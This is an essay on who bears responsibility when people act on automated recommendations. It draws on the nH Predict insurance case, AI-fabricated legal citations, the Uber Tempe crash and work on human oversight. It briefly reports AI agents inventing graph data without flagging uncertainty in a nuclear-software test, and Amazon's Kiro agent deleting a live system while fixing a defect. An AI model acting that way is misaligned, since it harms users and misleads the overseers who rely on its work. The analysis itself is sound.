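# Who is responsible when a person acts on an automated recommendation

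## The parties to a human-in-the-loop decision and the meanings of responsibility

In a human-in-the-loop decision, a computer system recommends an outcome and a person must approve, change or reject it before it takes effect. Doctors, judges, caseworkers and programmers now make some of their decisions this way. The person is expected to catch the system's errors. But it is harder to say who is responsible for a bad outcome when one organisation built the system, another may have deployed it, and a person, often short of time, approved the result. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists who write about the problem do not always mean the same thing by "responsible". A dispute over a nursing-home stay in Wisconsin illustrates most of these difficulties.

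### The nH Predict estimate for Frances Walter

In June 2019 Frances Walter, who was 85 and normally lived alone, was in a nursing home with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Her Medicare Advantage plan provided the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, through a private insurer, Security Health Plan. The insurer had hired naviHealth to manage its members' nursing-home care, and naviHealth's program, nH Predict, estimated that Walter would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT pieced together what happened next from her records, in a 2023 series that was a Pulitzer Prize finalist.

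An employee enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, including how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. nH Predict then looks for similar people among about six million past patients and produces a six-page report with an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that length of stay is "not some biological variable". It also depends on family support, how accessible the home is and what the patient can afford. An average is also a poor deadline, because patients who are sicker than the comparison group will reach it before they are ready to be discharged.

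naviHealth's staff referred to the estimate repeatedly when they assessed whether Walter still qualified for coverage. Two days before the denial, one of the company's medical directors, a physician, cited the 16.6 days again in finding that she had recovered enough to lose it. On the 17th day Security Health Plan stopped paying. Medical notes from that month described pain at the top of the scale and a patient who could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

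While Walter fought the denial, she had to spend down her life savings and enrol in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. After more than a year, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. She died shortly before Christmas 2022. Nobody outside naviHealth can tell whether the medical director would have decided differently without the number, and the same uncertainty affects the whole dispute about the tool.

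### Staff targets and the companies' account

Most of what outsiders know about naviHealth's inner workings dates from after UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought it in 2020. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a naviHealth care coordinator, typically a nurse or physical therapist, may approve further care, but only a medical director may deny it. A coordinator who cannot establish that the care is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director. naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

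According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, coordinators had a target in 2022 of keeping their patients' stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected. In 2023 the target was 1%. The company measured this across a coordinator's whole list, so if nH Predict projected a total of 100 days for ten patients in 2023, they could stay 101 days between them. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing her performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. Other former employees also described a risk of dismissal. A spokesperson said that the target was one measure among several and that the company did not apply it to an individual patient's care. The targets bear on how free later coordinators were to disagree with the program, but they cannot explain what happened to Walter, whose case came three years before the first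 of them.

Both companies insist that the tool decides nothing. naviHealth described its predictions as "estimates only" in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. UnitedHealth Group told the court that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict". In the same filing, it conceded that coordinators use the program to help set the date on which they review a case and either extend the stay or refer it for possible denial, though it added that they set the schedule on their own clinical judgement. This matters because the review date determines when a patient's coverage comes into question, and STAT reported that naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day projected. Walter's file is also some evidence against the claim that physicians do not rely on the tool,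 although it concerns another insurer and an earlier year, and a physician may cite a number without depending on it.

### The litigation

The main lawsuit, which does not involve Walter, is in federal court in Minnesota. The plaintiffs are the family of Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and other members of UnitedHealth's own plans. They want to represent everyone whose benefits the company denied through nH Predict. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions.

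In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, its intended benefits and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid coordinators and who sits on its internal AI Review Board, but it does not have to hand over the source code. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase does not show the effect of nH Predict alone. The court expressly deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage determinations.

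The widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate comes from the plaintiffs' complaint and refers to the share of appealed denials that were reversed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients probably had the strongest cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the tool is wrong.

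The case is still far from a verdict. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and sets a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed because, in its *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September, the court gave the plaintiffs another month for their expert evidence and told both sides to propose new deadlines for the rest.

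### The parties

The *developer* is the organisation that builds the system, called the "provider" in the European Union's AI Act. The *deployer* puts the system to use and sets the working conditions of the people who act on its output. In Walter's case, naviHealth was both. Security Health Plan was partly a deployer too, because it chose to run its members' care through naviHealth and stopped payment based on the result. In *Testimony for the United States Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, Christine Huberty (2023), a lawyer who represents Wisconsin patients without charge, said that this arrangement is usual and that the plans rarely speak with a patient's doctors or review the records, leaving the decision to contractors.

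The *decision-maker* is the person who acts on the recommendation. The medical director was the decision-maker for the denial. A care coordinator is a decision-maker only for approvals and referrals. Walter was the *affected person*, the person the decision was about. In developers' contracts and terms of service, *user* can mean a deployer, a decision-maker or a consumer, depending on who has agreed to the terms.

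naviHealth would presumably object that none of this applies, because nH Predict recommends nothing about coverage and merely forecasts a date. The objection has some force on paper. It loses most of it once managers judge staff by how closely their patients' stays match the forecast, since a number that employees must justify departing from works as a recommendation whatever its label.

### Four senses of responsibility

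People who argue over a case like this one often talk past each other because "responsible" has at least four meanings.

*Causal responsibility* means having helped to bring about the outcome. The estimate, the medical director's finding and the insurer's decision to stop paying all plausibly helped cause Walter's loss of coverage.

A person has *moral responsibility* for something when it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. Whether the medical director deserves blame depends on what they knew about Walter's condition and how free they were to approve more care.

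*Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Security Health Plan's decision came before a judge who could reject it, but only because Walter kept appealing for more than a year.

*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty. The judge put the cost of the disputed weeks on the insurer, not on the physician who had found Walter sufficiently recovered.

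A party can be responsible in one sense but not in another. A program can be a cause of harm, but few people would blame it, and no court can make it pay. An insurer can owe money for a denial that none of its employees examined. Much of the disagreement over automated recommendations comes from switching between these meanings, as when someone concludes that a physician is to blame because the physician signed, which is a causal fact and perhaps a legal one.

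### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of moral responsibility set two conditions, control and knowledge. A person has control if they could have acted otherwise and what happened depended on their choice. They meet the knowledge condition if they understood, or should have understood, what they were doing and what was likely to follow. Both go back to Aristotle, who held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that force and ignorance can each make an act involuntary, but that ignorance is no excuse when the person is to blame for it. Both conditions come in degrees, so a person can be partly to blame.

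At naviHealth, different people seem at times to have met the two conditions of knowledge and control. STAT found that in 2021 coordinators in at least two states complained that physicians were denying care to patients the coordinators had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. The coordinators knew the patients' condition but could not stop the denials. The physicians could stop them, but a supervisor told staff that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager said the company had not known of these complaints and trains physicians to read every document in a case.

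If the supervisor was right, the physician had control but lacked knowledge, which would not be much of a defence. Prashant Vaishnava, a former medical director at another firm that manages care for insurers, told STAT that a reviewer answers for everything in the file, "whether it's 300 pages or whether it's two pages". That standard is demanding, and its fairness depends on how many files the deployer requires a physician to review in a day and how it treats those who take longer.

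The developer chooses the data and the method, so it controls the estimate, but it does not know the individual patient. It can, however, know how often its estimates are wrong, and for which patients. Ross and Herman found that naviHealth had published no study of nH Predict's performance in practice.

### Two ways of passing responsibility on

A decision-maker can shift responsibility for a human-in-the-loop decision to the system by leaving it both the judgement and the blame. *Deference* here means following a recommendation because the system made it, without settling the question oneself. To *override* a recommendation is to decide against it. Staff can also pass blame to the people above them. Lynch used to tell angry families that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the final decision. Another employee, who phoned denials through to rehabilitation facilities, told them,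 "It's what they're making us do."

The developer may say that the decision-maker made the decision. naviHealth and UnitedHealth have consistently said this to reporters and in court. Their statement and the employees' complaints could both be true, because a physician may have signed every denial while many of the signatures only confirmed the program's date. The staff would then tell the patient that someone else made the decision, the company would say that a doctor did, and the patient might never find anyone who had considered the question.

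Writers disagree about who should be held responsible when a person acts on an automated recommendation. Some place responsibility on the final decision-maker, who had the power to reject the recommendation. Others place it on developers and deployers, and warn that the decision-maker may serve as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. Still others would divide responsibility among several parties, or think that some harms leave a responsibility gap, in which blame seems due but nobody meets the conditions for it.

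The choice between these views depends partly on facts: whether it is ever reasonable to defer to a system, whether people defer to avoid blame, how developers shift responsibility through their contracts and terms, and what the law lets them shift. Another is how prone people are to automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong automated advice or to miss what the system did not report. Provenance records, which log the data, system version, people and actions behind a decision, might settle some of these questions in particular cases, if someone keeps them and the affected person can see them.

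## The case for holding the final decision-maker responsible

Courts and professional bodies mostly hold that the person who makes the final decision is responsible for it, whatever a system recommended. They argue that a system's error does not excuse a person who could have rejected its output, though few claim that nobody else is ever at fault. IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* quotes a 2025 legal report which found that regulators and courts consistently want responsibility "anchored to human decision-makers". Some of the technology professionals interviewed for the article would hold the organisation responsible instead.

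### Four arguments

The decision-maker acts last, so they can still prevent the harm after everyone else has made their mistakes. A developer may know that its chatbot sometimes invents court cases, but does not read a lawyer's brief before the lawyer files it. In the English case *Davies v. Mann* (1842), a man left his donkey on a public road with its front feet tied, and a wagon ran it over. He recovered the donkey's value despite his carelessness, because the driver could have avoided the animal. Such cases gave rise to the rule of "last clear chance", which put the whole loss on whoever had the final opportunity to avoid it. England and most US states have since replaced that rule with ones that divide the loss according to fault, so the history supports placing some of the blame on the person who acts last, but not all of it.

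Another argument is that only the decision-maker knows the particular case. The American Medical Association (AMA) holds physicians responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's "unique circumstances, preferences, and goals". A system has only the data that somebody has entered, and the estimate for Frances Walter could not reflect her condition on the day her coverage ended. This argument assumes that the decision-maker has looked at the case. If they could have looked but did not, defenders of the view would instead blame them for not looking.

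The professions rely most on the argument that a professional can delegate a task to a tool but not the duty to do it properly. The American Society of Civil Engineers reasons in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that AI "cannot be held accountable" and so cannot replace an engineer's judgement. No board can revoke a program's licence, and if the duty passed to the program, nobody would owe that duty to the client.

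The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers applied this reasoning to a hypothetical engineer in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The engineer used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and then checked the facts against journal articles. The board accepted that the report had stayed under the engineer's control, though it faulted the engineer for uploading the client's data without permission and for leaving out technical citations. The engineer also used AI to draft construction plans, but gave them only a cursory review. The client found that dimensions were misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations were missing. The board called this unethical because the engineer had not kept "responsible charge" of the plans. Under the society's definition, an engineer must take part from conception to completion, and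 reviewing finished drawings is not enough. Many human-in-the-loop decisions would fail that test, since the person sees the case only when the recommendation is ready.

The last argument concerns incentives. Checking a recommendation is tedious and mostly benefits someone else, so people will probably do less of it if they do not have to answer for the result. The court cases below offer some evidence on this prediction.

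### Sanctions for citations invented by AI

Language models sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist, and some lawyers have filed these citations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of the resulting rulings. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, so the true number of such filings must be higher. An analysis described in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) found that 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves. The argument from professional duty does not apply to them.

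The leading English decision is the High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a client suing two banks for £89.4 million did his own legal research, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor submitted it to the court unchecked. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge hearing the application.

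The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or relied on someone else's. It compared this duty to that of a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work. The client had apologised and tried to take all the blame, but the judges said his errors did not absolve his lawyers. They accepted that the solicitor had not known the citations were false, which ruled out contempt of court, but referred him to his regulator for failing to check them.

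In the other case, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent decisions on behalf of a homeless man. She denied using AI, and the court did not settle whether she had. It pointed out that she could have looked the cases up on the free National Archives website. It referred her to her regulator and asked the regulator to examine her supervision too. But it cleared a paralegal who had sent the other side a letter dismissing the errors. The paralegal had acted on her supervisor's instructions, and the barrister had written the text. The court looked for the people who had both a duty to check and the authority to act on what they found, rather than the person who took the final step.

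American judges have reasoned in much the same way. In February 2026, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. She wrote that lawyers could no longer plead ignorance of the risks, that existing rules were adequate, and that the court would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been candid. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes another case, in which a clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. He was still the only person who could have stopped the second set of errors, and the judge fined him $1,000.

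The penalty can also fall on someone who had no chance to check. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases the brief cited did not exist. After he filed false citations three times, the judge entered judgment against his client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

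It is hard to tell whether sanctions make lawyers check more. The judges in the English decision concluded that professional guidance alone had not worked. By October 2026, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected or confirmed UK cases (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Worldwide, Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, but Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI tools. Nobody knows how many false citations lawyers would have filed without the threat of punishment, so we cannot use these figures to confirm or refute the argument from incentives.

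Legal citations are also an unusually favourable example for holding the final decision-maker responsible. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, has the training to understand it and can delete the citation without asking anyone. A physician has no database that gives the right length of stay for a particular patient.

### The learned intermediary doctrine

US law applies a version of this view to medicine. Manufacturers must normally warn users about the dangers of their products. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet this duty by adequately warning the physician, who then decides what to prescribe and what to tell the patient. The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), a federal appeal about a drug that had damaged a patient's eyesight. The manufacturer lost because it had not properly warned doctors.

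The doctrine rests on the assumption that a physician will weigh the drug's risks against the patient's needs. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a Texas clinic gave a baby a polio vaccine without any doctor considering the case, and the baby developed polio. The appeals court held that the manufacturer should have made sure the warning reached the parents, because it had reason to know that no physician would make an individual judgement. The doctrine also covers only warnings, so it does not excuse a manufacturer that designed its product badly.

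A developer of diagnostic software could argue by analogy that it has met its responsibility once it has told physicians what the software can and cannot do. That argument would succeed only if the developer disclosed how often the software is wrong and for which patients, and if physicians made their own judgement. naviHealth would have struggled to disclose those error rates for nH Predict, because no study of it had been published.

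US regulation of medical software relies on a similar assumption. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, provided, among other things, that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a health lawyer, told Law360 that Congress saw no need to regulate such software because the physician still made the decision. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license US doctors. Its *FSMB Recommendations for the Ethical Integration of AI in Healthcare* also holds physicians ultimately responsible for any harm that results from their use of AI, to a degree that depends on the tool's risk and on how closely its function resembles medical practice.

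### The human-as-author rule

Programmers now direct AI agents that write, run and test code with little help, which makes it less obvious who the author is. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, propose a rule for safety-critical projects. Under their rule, the person who directs the work is the author of the resulting code, however much of it the agent wrote, and is responsible for what they submit.

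The rule also protects independent review. Nuclear quality standards require someone other than the originator to verify the software. If the agent counted as the originator, the person directing it could act as the independent reviewer, and a check meant for two people would need only one. Under the proposal, the director is the originator, so another human must do the review, and an AI reviewer is not enough.

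Bhave and colleagues tried their guidance on TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion plant. They used agents to build two test cases that compare the program's results with published experiments. In one, the agent left a term out of an equation, copying an ambiguity in the original paper, and the simulation overestimated the trapped tritium. Human review and extensive testing exposed the mistake, which automated checks alone had missed. In the other, the agent was supposed to read data points off a graph but invented some of them without indicating any uncertainty, and the researchers had to redo that work by hand. These examples show why a human reviewer is useful, but the rule is still a proposal that its designers have tried on only one program.

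### The cost of checking

All of this assumes that people have time to check the system's output. The system saves time only if getting a draft from it and checking that draft take less time than doing the task without it. When checking takes about as long as doing the work, a person who saves time has probably not checked properly. Nicholas Blomfield, a solicitor, makes the related point in *Barrister* magazine that courts will probably give weight only to human involvement that is real and informed, and that such involvement takes away some of the efficiency the system was supposed to provide.

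How serious the problem is depends on the task. Bhave and colleagues report that a test case that once took an experienced contributor four or five days took about six hours with an agent. The comparison is uncontrolled and leaves out independent review, which they say grows with the volume of code. Even so, the saving leaves time for a lot of checking. Legal citations are harder to check than they first appear. In the analysis that Legal Reader describes, about half of the errors were invented cases, which a quick search would expose. Most of the others were misdescribed rulings or false quotations, and to find those a lawyer has to open the decision and often read much of it. Fully checking a forecast such as nH Predict's means reassessing the patient, which is the whole original task.

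Defenders of the view can reply that nobody has a right to save time by putting someone else at risk. If a professional cannot check a tool's output with reasonable effort, they can decline to use the tool. This reply works well for a lawyer who runs their own practice and chose the chatbot. The Idaho rule also assumes a developer who actively directs the agent and can discard its work.

An employee may not have that choice. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for refusing a lawful instruction, and an instruction to use approved software is normally lawful. Many states make a narrow exception for dismissals that violate public policy. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), New Jersey's highest court accepted that a professional code of ethics can sometimes protect an employee who refuses to act against it. But the court ruled against the plaintiff, a physician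 who had objected to testing a drug that contained saccharin.

An employee who is ordered to use a system can still decide independently if they have enough time to examine its output. The main difficulty arises when the employer also sets a workload that leaves no time to check, or penalises staff who depart from the recommendation. Even then, an engineer can refuse to sign, and the professional codes would require it. But it seems unfair to treat a naviHealth coordinator's compliance with the length-of-stay targets as a free choice, though the coordinator might still be to blame for hiding what they knew.

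### Time, information and authority

The view therefore holds only if the decision-maker has enough time to examine the case, which depends on how many cases they have and how long a real check takes. They also need information about the affected person and about the system, including why it made its recommendation and in what kinds of case it tends to fail. Finally, they need the authority to override the recommendation without a penalty that would deter a reasonably conscientious person.

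North Carolina's rule on responsible charge, as summarised by the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026), requires an engineer to have full professional knowledge of the work and the authority to change or reject it while it is in progress. Meeting these conditions is part of the engineer's duty, so an engineer who does not meet them should not certify the work. This is reasonable for engineers because they can withhold a signature that the project needs, but caseworkers and claims staff seldom have such leverage.

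The lawyer in *Fletcher* appears to have met all three conditions, so the fine is easy to defend. The naviHealth physicians had the authority to approve care, but it is unclear whether they had the time. When a condition is not met, the decision-maker may still bear some blame, for instance for signing without protest, but much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the workload, withheld the information or punished disagreement. Some of the professional bodies already consider people other than the signer. In a separate position statement, NSPE proposes that people who design, develop or deploy AI that directly affects public safety be held to the standards of licensed engineers.

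## The case for holding developers and deployers responsible

The opposing view puts more weight on the choices developers and deployers make about software, workload, training and staffing before the decision-maker sees the case. If those choices leave the decision-maker unable to catch an error, it seems wrong to blame that person for missing it.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish makes the best-known version of this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can protect the technology in a similar way, by taking the blame while people go on thinking that the system is sound.

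Her explanation is that responsibility has stayed with human operators even as control has shifted to automated systems. Autopilots now do most of the flying on many routes, but a US regulation still makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. The rules for certifying autopilots also tend to leave the pilot at fault. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and certification doesn't account for how hours of passive monitoring may have dulled the pilot's attention and skills by then.

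Elish expects operators to be wrongly blamed mainly after sudden, heavily publicised accidents in which the machine did roughly what its designers intended. By contrast, technicians escaped blame when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. Because of a software error, its display could indicate that no dose had been delivered when one had. The public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

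### Three Mile Island

One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m., two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started. But workers had left valves on the backup line closed after a routine test two days earlier, and the operators did not notice. A relief valve then opened to release pressure, as it should have, but then jammed open, so cooling water drained away.

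The operators had no direct reading of how much cooling water was left, so they inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They thought the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming human error. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish points to the part played by managers, who had known about clogging at the plant for weeks but kept the reactor running, and who had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

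The operators made things worse, and the plant might have been safer if they had left the automatic system alone. But they acted on misleading information from instruments that somebody else had designed, which is a fairly good excuse under the knowledge condition. Elish's evidence about public opinion is weaker. She relies on selected headlines and official statements, which cannot show how often people blame operators unfairly. Psychologists have since tested that question in experiments.

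At Three Mile Island, the system acted on its own and the operators were there to step in, so it was not strictly a human-in-the-loop decision. The same is true of the crash that people now most often use to illustrate Elish's idea. Someone who has to step in usually has much less time than a physician reviewing a file.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own experimental driving system, so the company was both developer and deployer. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates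 transport accidents.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The label changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and begins a one-second pause before any braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
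| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left, at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed the object's label, it discarded its record of where the object had been, so it could not detect that Herzberg was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the driver to act during the pause, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. Once the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, even though hard braking might have made the impact less severe.

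Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

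Vasquez looked down at the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. According to records from a video service, her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react, and would probably have avoided her or lessened the impact.

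Her account has changed. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its log shows no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later said that she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). The camera did not show where her personal phone was during the drive. If the lawyers were right, Uber might share the blame even for the distraction, depending on whether it expected drivers to monitor those messages while driving.

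### The NTSB's findings about Uber

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. It then gave both jobs to the driver, who could make notes on a tablet. This let Uber run more cars. Other companies, including Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

A camera in the car filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even these few checks caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in that field. Uber trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers, so it very likely knew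 when it wrote the software that the cars could encounter them.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to guard against inattention as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. These findings do not assign fault or legal liability, which the agency's rules forbid. In a separate statement, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, accused both Uber and the driver of complacency. He thought Uber had dropped the second person partly because the tests were going so well.

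### The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez

Within about a week of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault. The county prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another Arizona county to decide whether to charge anyone. Polk (2019), that county's chief prosecutor, replied in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. Polk also recommended an expert analysis of what the driver could have seen, because the released video probably did not show the scene accurately.

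Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that without a second employee in the car, a crash was only a matter of time.

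Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* calls Vasquez a "liability sponge" who absorbed the consequences of bad design. The label fits the criminal case, in which only Vasquez faced prison, but it is less accurate for liability as a whole because Uber paid the family a settlement. Arizona's governor also stopped the company from testing in the state.

### Ben Green on oversight rules

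Uber chose to rely on a human monitor. Many governments require similar human oversight when public agencies use algorithms to make decisions about people. Green (2022) examined 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

He first argues that these rules fail because people cannot reliably do the job the rules give them. An official who is supposed to notice wrong risk scores will often miss them, or will override correct ones.

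His second argument is that a failed safeguard can be worse than an obvious lack of one. An agency can adopt an algorithm that is inaccurate or that the public distrusts by adding a human reviewer and presenting the algorithm as mere advice. The reviewer provides what Green calls a "false sense of security". When someone is harmed, the vendor and the agency can both blame the official who approved the decision. The rule has then helped to legitimise a system that the agency might otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

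The first argument depends largely on the evidence about how often people catch errors. The second also depends on what agencies would have done without the rule, which a survey of policies cannot show. Some agencies would probably have adopted the same algorithms with no review at all.

Green would require an agency, before it deploys an algorithm, to explain why using one is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The agency could not answer a complaint just by showing that a person had signed off on the decision.

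### The jobs given to a human in the loop

Oversight is hard to evaluate without knowing what the person is there to do. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they notice that an algorithm lacks something, such as judgement or compassion, and add a person to supply it. They assume the combination will have the strengths of both, but it can also have new weaknesses, as when a driver has to take control with one second's notice.

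The three law professors distinguish nine roles, several of which one person may hold at once:

- *Corrective*: fixing errors, adjusting for unusual situations or countering bias.
- *Resilience*: taking over or shutting the system down when it fails.
- *Justificatory*: giving reasons that make the decision legitimate.
- *Dignitary*: protecting affected people from the indignity of having a machine decide about them.
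- *Accountability*: being someone who can answer for the outcome, or bear liability for it.
- *Stand-in*: serving as proof that the organisation has done something about a concern.
- *Friction*: slowing the process down.
- *Warm body*: keeping a human in a job.
- *Interface*: helping other people to deal with the system.

Someone who is there to correct errors needs time, information and authority, while someone who is there only to absorb liability needs none of them. A deployer may say it has given a person the first role but provide only the conditions for the second, perhaps without intending to, so outsiders have to judge the role by what the person could actually do. Uber gave Vasquez a resilience role, then removed the colleague and the automatic brakes that would have backed her up. Crootof and colleagues conclude that the law should regulate the whole system, including the person's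 working conditions, and not simply require that a person be present.

Similar disputes now arise over AI agents. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, warn that a required review step can act as a "liability shield" for the organisation. They discuss an incident in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in one of the company's online services. The agent instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That explanation has some merit, since an agent with narrower permissions could not have done the same damage. But Amazon had not extended its rule that two people must approve such changes to its agent, and the engineer could not have stopped the deletion once it began.

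### Agency laundering

Elish describes where blame ends up, while the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe how an organisation wrongly avoids it. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), they argue that an organisation launders its agency when it uses a technology or process to obscure its own moral responsibility.

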